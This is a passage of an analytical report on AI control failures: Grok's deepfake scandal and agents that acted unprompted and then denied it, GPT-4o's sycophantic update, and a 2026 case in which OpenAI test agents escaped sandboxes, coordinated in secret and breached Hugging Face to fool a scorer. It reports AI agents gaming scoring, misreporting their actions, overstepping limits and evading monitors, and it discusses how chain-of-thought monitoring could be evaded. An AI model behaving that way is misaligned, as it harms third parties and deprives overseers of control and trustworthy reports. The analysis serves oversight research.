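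On 9 January 2026 the company limited the feature to paying users, which Virginia argues "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from putting real people into revealing clothing. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app still produced such images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still available on the platform.

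Governments responded faster than usual. Indonesia and Malaysia announced temporary bans. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and two weeks later the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. California ordered xAI to stop. Baltimore sued in March, Virginia and Oregon sued in November, and New Mexico then sued both xAI and Musk personally, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026).

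### Which episodes were failures of control

Grok's behaviour can support the claim that poor understanding leads to loss of control only if xAI did not want that behaviour. If the company was content with what Grok did, the episode is evidence about its values or incentives instead. How xAI reacted once it knew is a better guide to what it wanted than its public statements, which are unreliable because a company has good reason to call an embarrassing decision a malfunction.

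In July 2025, xAI disabled Grok's account on X after 16 hours. In the image scandal, it took 11 days to restrict the feature to paying users and 16 days to announce a block on undressing people. xAI could plainly have switched the feature off, but it left it on. Masnick and Bode describe Musk himself asking Grok to put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replying "perfect" to the result. At least until mid-January, xAI's toleration explains the sexualised images of adults far better than loss of control does. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, went further, calling the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature".

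The images of children are harder to classify. xAI calls such material abhorrent, says that "bad actors" worked around its safeguards, and in July 2026 sued a user whom it accused of making it (Maruf, *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). The company probably did not want these images, but it had chosen a permissive system, which was always likely to produce some. The problems that continued after 14 January could reflect a real failure of control or a half-hearted effort to fix them, and the public evidence does not show which. Reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, but this could reflect more abuse, better detection or both.

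The May episode was a control failure if xAI's account is true. Since the company never named the person responsible, outsiders cannot rule out that somebody senior approved of the change. The July episode was partly what xAI had asked for and partly a control failure. xAI had asked for a provocative chatbot, and in that sense Gizmodo was right to argue that Grok "was just following orders". But the company disabled Grok just before a major launch, which it is unlikely to have done if it was happy with the result.

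In a later, more clear-cut episode, in August 2026, Grok made false accusations against Musk himself, which nobody at xAI can have wanted. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports the chatbot's own explanation, a "prompt injection", in which a model treats text from an outsider as an instruction. Chatbots' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, so the cause is uncertain.

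The image scandal, the most harmful episode, was therefore the weakest example of lost control. It fits the objection from self-interest better, because the feature attracted users while strangers bore most of the harm. The May incident was a failure of control but had little to do with social understanding, and only the July incident clearly combined the two.

### Grok's agents in late 2026

xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and has changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. It also sells AI agents, which raise the question of control more directly than a chatbot does.

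In November 2026 the security company NewCore reported on Grok Bot, an agent that can use a person's email, calendar and other accounts. Over five days, agents on two employees' laptops made 31 requests for data that nobody had asked for, some at night or with the laptop closed. One employee told the agent four times to stop acting on its own initiative. It agreed, carried on, and later said it had been inactive, according to Le Fil IA's *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026).

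SpaceXSI had designed the bot to wake up and check on things in the background by itself, and no instruction in the chat could switch this off (Ubergizmo, *A Bug Or A Feature?*, 2026). The check-ins left no record in the chat history, which may be why the bot denied them. The bot did ask for permission before changing anything. The users had lost control of the agent, but its developer had not, except that the company presumably did not want the bot to make false promises. Eight days after NewCore's report, the company added an off switch, although the feature stays on by default and only a team's administrators can disable it. NewCore benefits from alarm about agents because it sells software that sits between them and people's accounts, but the new switch suggests that its complaint was fair.

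Two other cases were security failures. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that in October, Grok Bot revealed a chief executive's bank balances to colleagues on Slack after several agents had shared one cloud computer. In November, *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) described a flaw in the company's coding agent that had exposed data from thousands of users and from SpaceXSI itself. The company did not take great care to protect even its own data, which counts against the objection from self-interest.

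There appears to be no public report of a Grok agent escaping from a sandbox or sabotaging its developer's work, as agents from some more careful developers have done. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened, because xAI publishes so little about its internal tests.

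## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025

xAI had asked for a provocative chatbot, which makes it hard to say how far Grok escaped its control. ChatGPT's behaviour in April 2025 is easier to classify. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. OpenAI then released a version of ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic than the last.

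OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Other replies were dangerous. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

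Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a far more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), admitting that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

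### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI takes a model that has learned to predict text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, such as whether replies are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The weight on each signal largely determines how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour replies that agree with them. The update also included several other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

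Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest reply's total score is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The honest reply scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Suppose *w* starts at zero and three changes each add 0.12 to it. The honest reply would still score higher after one or two of these changes, but all three bring *w* to 0.36, and training starts to favour the flattering reply.

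A rating records whether someone liked a reply when they read it. Whether the advice was good may only become clear months later, for example after a business has failed, and nobody goes back to rate it then. OpenAI had used approval as a stand-in for its users' interests, and training pushed the model towards replies that users liked but that did not serve those interests. This is close to reward hacking, although the model did not need to find a loophole, because flattery was one of the things users were rewarding.

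Other developers' training has similar effects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of openly available models from five families, at stages from the raw text predictor to the released product. The raw models rarely abandoned an answer because a user objected, but every version with later training showed this behaviour. When the user suggested an alternative, most of these versions gave up confident answers as often as uncertain ones. A developer that trains a chatbot in the usual way should therefore expect some sycophancy and test for it.

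### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between replies, usage | Users liked it |
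| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Slightly "off" |

The A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, had the same weakness as the training. Both relied on what users liked in the short term, so a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well. Adding more users to the test would only have measured their preference more precisely. The safety evaluations had a different gap, since they focused mostly on people misusing the model and much less on what the model might do to an ordinary person who trusted it.

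None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have foreseen the need for one.

Only the expert testers' impressions counted against the update, while the quantitative results were good. OpenAI decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

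The published accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily, at a time when the return rate had become an important measure of success. OpenAI does not mention the return rate in its accounts. If the employees are right, the managers who approved the launch had a fairly specific warning and a commercial reason to discount it.

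### What people at OpenAI already knew

OpenAI presented the episode partly as a failure to understand its users. It said that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

Some OpenAI staff had seen the danger much earlier. In 2020, the company's technology powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users from chatbots trained to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

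More warnings came shortly before the update. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a rush of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no human had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

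OpenAI had also begun to study the question with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In autumn 2024 the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Frequent use is therefore a poor sign that a chatbot is good for someone, although the results don't show that heavy use caused harm, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

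Of the cases so far, this one most directly fits the claim that poor understanding of social effects leads to unwanted behaviour. The decision to launch relied on the mistaken belief that what people liked in a brief test would be good for them, and this belief affected both the training and the main test. But several people at OpenAI knew the belief was wrong. Hiring more people like them might have achieved little unless they also had a test that could block a launch, so the case supports the strong form of the claim less well than it first seems to.

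### Whether it shows correction or lost control

A more favourable reading is that OpenAI's control worked. The company noticed the fault within two days of completing the rollout, reduced it the same night and removed the update soon afterwards. It was slower than xAI, which took 16 hours to disable Grok in July 2025, but Grok's praise for Hitler was much easier to notice than GPT-4o's excessive praise for a business plan. The software developer Simon Willison, who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison (2025)).

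OpenAI also promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence of them was a tester's impression and the A/B test results looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, planned an extra test phase with volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates. These changes address the causes much better than xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts did.

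On this evidence, the April update was a control failure rather than a loss of control, because OpenAI could stop the behaviour and did. But the version it restored, a late March update known internally as GG, weakens this favourable reading. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not restore an older version because that would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. It told the public that the restored version was "more balanced", which was true only compared with the version it had just removed.

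GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August. OpenAI quickly corrected the flattery that people laughed at, but a milder form lasted for months. The milder form is harder to call a control failure, because the company knew about it and accepted it in return for other benefits. The speed of correction also depended on users recognising the flattery, as those who complained in April did, because people who believe flattery have no reason to report it.

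### Users in crisis

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

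These estimates do not measure how many people ChatGPT made ill, because any group of 800 million includes many people with psychosis, some of whom would have shown the same signs in a conversation with anyone. Altman has said that serious problems affect "a very small percentage" of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

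GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o had and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, and some users found it cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, so the incentive that had favoured the April update remained.

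### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. He had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the withdrawn update existed. Their case, like most of the later ones, therefore concerns the wider design of ChatGPT more than the few days in April when it was most flattering.

Seven more suits, filed in November 2025, allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune (2025)). Four of the people concerned had died by suicide. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the suit claims that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions about her (Fortune (2025)).

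In February 2026, a California court ordered that the first 12 product liability cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among eight of these cases, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The number had reached 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

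OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product and that decisions such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects in it. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The ruling concerned the suit's overlap with the state proceedings and did not settle who was at fault.

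According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and many of the claims resemble those that Meta had settled in August.

The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how much harm ChatGPT has done, because publicity attracts claims and many people who die by suicide will have used a product this popular. ChatGPT's messages in each conversation are much better evidence. One recent lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 became the default. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If a court accepts this, OpenAI's 2025 corrections did not go far enough.

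### Sycophancy across developers

More recent research suggests that excessive agreement remains common, although companies are hard to compare. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study of advice about personal relationships, in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared three small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on four topics of opinion. The models mostly avoided agreeing with the user by staying neutral, and Gemini was the most willing to disagree. But all three models are now old, and neutrality on a philosophical question is weak evidence of how a model treats somebody who wants approval for quitting their medication.

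A model's measured sycophancy can depend on how researchers access it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) put the same 1,000 prompts to several models through their ordinary chat pages and through the programming interface (API). The prompts came from people whom an online community had judged to be at fault in the conflicts they described, so a model that reassured them was probably being too kind. A low sycophancy score in an API test may therefore not hold for the chatbot that the public uses.

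## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. The agents were taking a test inside OpenAI's research systems, so no customer could have warned the company. By contrast, when an update made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, users complained at once and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

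The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

The two detailed accounts of what happened are a technical report from OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control.

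### What the agents did

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave each other notes on a shared service meant for downloading software, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of its production systems and copied some private data and code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now available to the public.

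Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early news reports had said that the agents were trying to steal the answers. But within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and received full marks.

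The agents' instructions allowed only one method, using the flaw named in the task. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, and one of them added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." While the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. A few refused. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried, in some cases because they saw no way to reach one.

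OpenAI did not end the attack. Most of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. This was a loss-of-control incident, even though people later stopped the agents, because for several days nobody responsible for them knew there was anything to stop. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it would count as a "deviation", the mildest degree, because Hugging Face contained the damage fairly easily.

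### Six weeks of warnings

Since May, when OpenAI was still training the models, agents had already been exchanging notes through the same service they used for the July message board. This timeline combines OpenAI's technical report with its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 May | One agent with an impossible task tried to get online. Another left a note asking for a missing file. | Did not notice |
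| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet. | A team saw an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the download service. | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service. | Opened a security incident and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | The tests resumed. | Approved the restart |
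| 8 July | Agents got back online and set up a new board. | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. | Asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. | An alert started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and then the public |

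The first sighting came more than six weeks before the breach, the June alert two weeks before and the outage six days before. On 11 June, about two weeks after the first sighting, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model with access to the same service and to the notes that earlier agents had left there. The date comes from a talk OpenAI gave at Black Hat, a security conference, and is reported in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

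OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the breach. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before disclosing it publicly, and still did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI found some Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had collected, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them.

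### Why nobody put the warnings together

OpenAI has not fully explained why the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that a team had seen in May. It says the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to those leaders, and that it is still reviewing how this happened. But its technical report records that the staff who responded to the June alert had traced it to agents using a message board, so employees had come across the board twice by 5 July.

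As one of its remedies, OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. This suggests that it had no clear rules on these points before. In May, an employee who saw an agent on the internet without permission may not have been required to tell the security team, and in June the on-call staff may have had no standard for deciding that a test had become dangerous.

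The event also called for expertise in both security and alignment. Security staff look for intruders and weak points in the network, while alignment researchers look for models that behave in ways nobody wanted. An agent that breaks into a server to leave a note for another agent is a concern for both. OpenAI's leaders treated the outage as a security problem, and the security response was quick and fairly competent. In two days the responders removed the credentials that agents had been sharing, blocked the flaw the agents had used, reported it to the service's maker and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the board, although that was not its purpose.

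The leaders did not know that this behaviour dated back to training. Repairing a server closes one route, but a model that has learned to look for such routes will look for another. The model behind most of the attack was trained while the earlier board was in use. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within a day of the restart, its agents were back on the internet. In Leveson's terms, the people in control had the wrong model of the process. They thought the only problem was a faulty server, when the agents had also learned to cooperate in ways nobody had approved.

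The pattern resembles Three Mile Island, where the supplier knew about the problem with the emergency cooling and the operators did not. It also resembles what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy, since nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI hid the May sighting. It fits normalisation of deviance less well. The advice in June to let the test continue could mean that staff had come to see such behaviour as normal or, equally, that they had never seen anything like it. OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind it.

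The company concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter account, published the same day, it says they "should have".

### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' behaviour begins with the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to find the board and join in the longer OpenAI let them work.

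Some of these tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators had warned that certain flaws might not give access to the flag, and they estimated, according to Wijk and colleagues, that this is true of 30% to 40% of the tasks. That is well above 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had got it, so models could "solve" some impossible tasks by cheating. On either figure, OpenAI gave very persistent agents tasks that might have had no solution, judging by its own records and the creators' warning.

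After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises outside systems while attempting ExploitGym. It also found that the safeguards it had left out (the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get) could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold.

This is a large effect, but it may not have been enough. A hundredfold cut in the number of attackers would leave about seven out of 700, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face. However, much of the attack depended on agents sharing discoveries, and seven agents might never have found each other. The usual reason for removing safeguards in a test also applies better to some safeguards than to others. A filter that blocks hacking would make a hacking test pointless, but an instruction to stay inside the sandbox probably would not.

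OpenAI also reports that AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was already using such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. However, its claim about the alarm is based on the version in use by late August, which it had improved with the incident in mind. A known attack is easier to detect than a new one, so the July version might have done worse.

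An earlier alarm would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI had already received one two weeks before the breach, and its staff let the test continue.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI found that its own training had encouraged the agents to behave as they did, so the safeguards it had not switched on were only part of the cause of the breach.

In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. Before doing so, it had written, "Could there be a grading integrity issue", and decided that there was no problem. The training process gave it a high reward. In another case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but its tools couldn't set the time. It took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and was rewarded.

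Broken tasks like the second one train agents to tamper even when they rarely try it. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at a task with no honest solution. In 980 they play fair and earn nothing, and in the other 20 they tamper with the system, which works five times. Tampering occurred in only 2% of the attempts but earned all of the reward, so it is the only successful behaviour that training can reinforce.

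OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training progressed. The overall rate of forbidden communication between agents had stayed about the same, but serious violations, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. The company believes the agents were extending behaviour it had deliberately taught them, because it trains some of its models to work in teams. It had also trained this model to be persistent. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, treats the reinforcement as inadvertent. That seems right, but OpenAI did want both the teamwork and the persistence that contributed to it.

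This evidence comes from only part of one training run, and OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what happened in July. Even so, it is more worrying than the missing safeguards, because OpenAI had been rewarding this behaviour for weeks and discovered the trend only when it searched old records after the breach. As with GPT-4o's flattery, the models had learned to pursue a score instead of what OpenAI wanted.

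### Whether the agents only did as asked

Several experts object to the idea that the agents "went rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The mathematician Ann Dooms, in a comment published by VUB, her university in Brussels, sees agents without malicious intentions working under inadequate systems for scoring them and detecting what they did. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, which draws on both reports, makes a similar case and stresses how the company had set up the test.

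Nothing in the record suggests malice or rebellion. The agents were pursuing a passing mark, as OpenAI had trained them to do. But Woodward's remark is true only of that goal, not of how they pursued it. Their instructions were to use a particular flaw in a particular program. They instead attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, while writing that this was outside the test's scope.

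Others suspect that OpenAI benefits from the story. Live Science quotes a warning to separate the technical evidence from the marketing, because AI companies have every incentive to make their models look extraordinarily capable. The caution was sensible in July, when the public had little except OpenAI's word. It is less persuasive now, because Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, published its own technical account, and had no reason to exaggerate the attacker's abilities. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained at the time that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied.

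The dispute matters for deciding what to fix. If the agents only carried out a badly designed task, better tasks and stronger sandboxes would solve most of the problem. If they also ignored limits they had understood, one badly designed task can still cause an incident at a company that usually designs them well.

### Preventable lapse or unsolved technical problem

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, now works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. In her view, talking about models as if they have intentions lets the company avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful its products are. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, also calls the incident a human failure and points out that events moved slowly enough for people to intervene.

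Much of the evidence supports the view that weak organisational competence and safety culture contributed to the breach. During a hacking test, OpenAI gave agents access to a service that was connected to the internet, and many of the agents shared credentials. It ran the test without monitors that it already used elsewhere. Two days after discovering that agents had taken over the service, it restarted the test and left the agents connected to a rebuilt version of the service. OpenAI could have avoided these mistakes without a scientific breakthrough. It says that the incident "should never have occurred".

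The opposite reading emphasises the agents' abilities. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody, including the software's maker, had known about. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly ordinary. *Going rogue* (Haggstrom) calls the breach the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching a level at which it could become catastrophically dangerous. On this view, a tighter sandbox works only until the next model escapes it, because nobody yet knows how to train an agent that is very persistent and also reliably stops where it should.

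OpenAI's later findings strengthen this reading. In August, its technical report called the breach "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September, a wider review of OpenAI's training and testing had found enough other misbehaviour online for the company to notify dozens of third parties. Agents had got past other organisations' access controls, used exposed credentials and posted unwanted material on websites. The Hugging Face breach was still the most severe of these incidents.

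The technical problem explains why the agents tried to get out, and some agents would probably have tried at any company using similar training methods. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. But the technical problem does not explain why OpenAI's agents had six weeks to practise. A better-organised company could have stopped them in May, June or early July, even if it could not make them trustworthy. That would have prevented the breach but left the training problem unsolved.

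That makes the case strong evidence for a link between organisational competence and control, but it offers very little support for the idea that a poor grasp of social consequences was to blame. Everyone at OpenAI knew that breaking into another company was harmful, and a sociologist on the staff would not have connected the May sighting to the July outage. The company failed to foresee how its agents would behave as a group. It had planned for thousands of agents, each alone in its sandbox, but the agents divided up work and persuaded some among them to sacrifice their own chances for the rest.

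The case also counts against the objection that self-interest would lead a firm to guard at least its own systems. According to Sabin, the agents were able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets on 19 July, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI failed to protect these secrets even though it had a strong interest in doing so.

### What OpenAI changed

The most important change puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In June, staff could let a test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. Now, monitors page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and those staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before the Challenger launch, the burden fell on the engineers who wanted to wait.

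The company also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It reduced its research systems' access to the internet, locked away the internal model and temporarily paused some training. It is also teaching its models to report a broken task or stop, and rewarding them when they do. This addresses the cause more directly than a stronger sandbox.

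The 30-minute rule deals with the mistake of 27 June, and the rules on who may approve a restart deal with the one on 7 July. The May sighting is harder to guard against, because acting on it depended on an employee recognising that something odd was also important. OpenAI's plan covers reports from staff as well as automatic alerts, but in August the company was still working out which behaviours should trigger a response and building the tools to shut down a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

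Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only while the model writes its intentions down. In July the agents did so openly. They put a lot of effort into faking records of their actions to fool the scorer, but little into disguising their reasoning. A later model might be less open, particularly if training penalised it for writing down a forbidden plan and so taught it to leave the plan out.

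### The dispute over the investigation

Calls for an outside account of the breach began immediately. AI executives publicly demanded details, and OpenAI promised a technical report (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm but asked it for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

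OpenAI then invited in the three researchers from METR and Redwood Research. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) praise the researchers and the invitation but call the limits on the work terrifying. They object that the company responsible for the breach decided who would investigate and what the investigators would see.

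The limits were considerable:

- **Time.** The researchers had six days on site to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million entries from the board.
- **Scope.** They covered only 26 June to 13 July. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had handled the warnings.
- **Access.** They could not run the internal model behind 95% of the agents.
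- **Tools.** They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.
- **Control of the text.** OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public.

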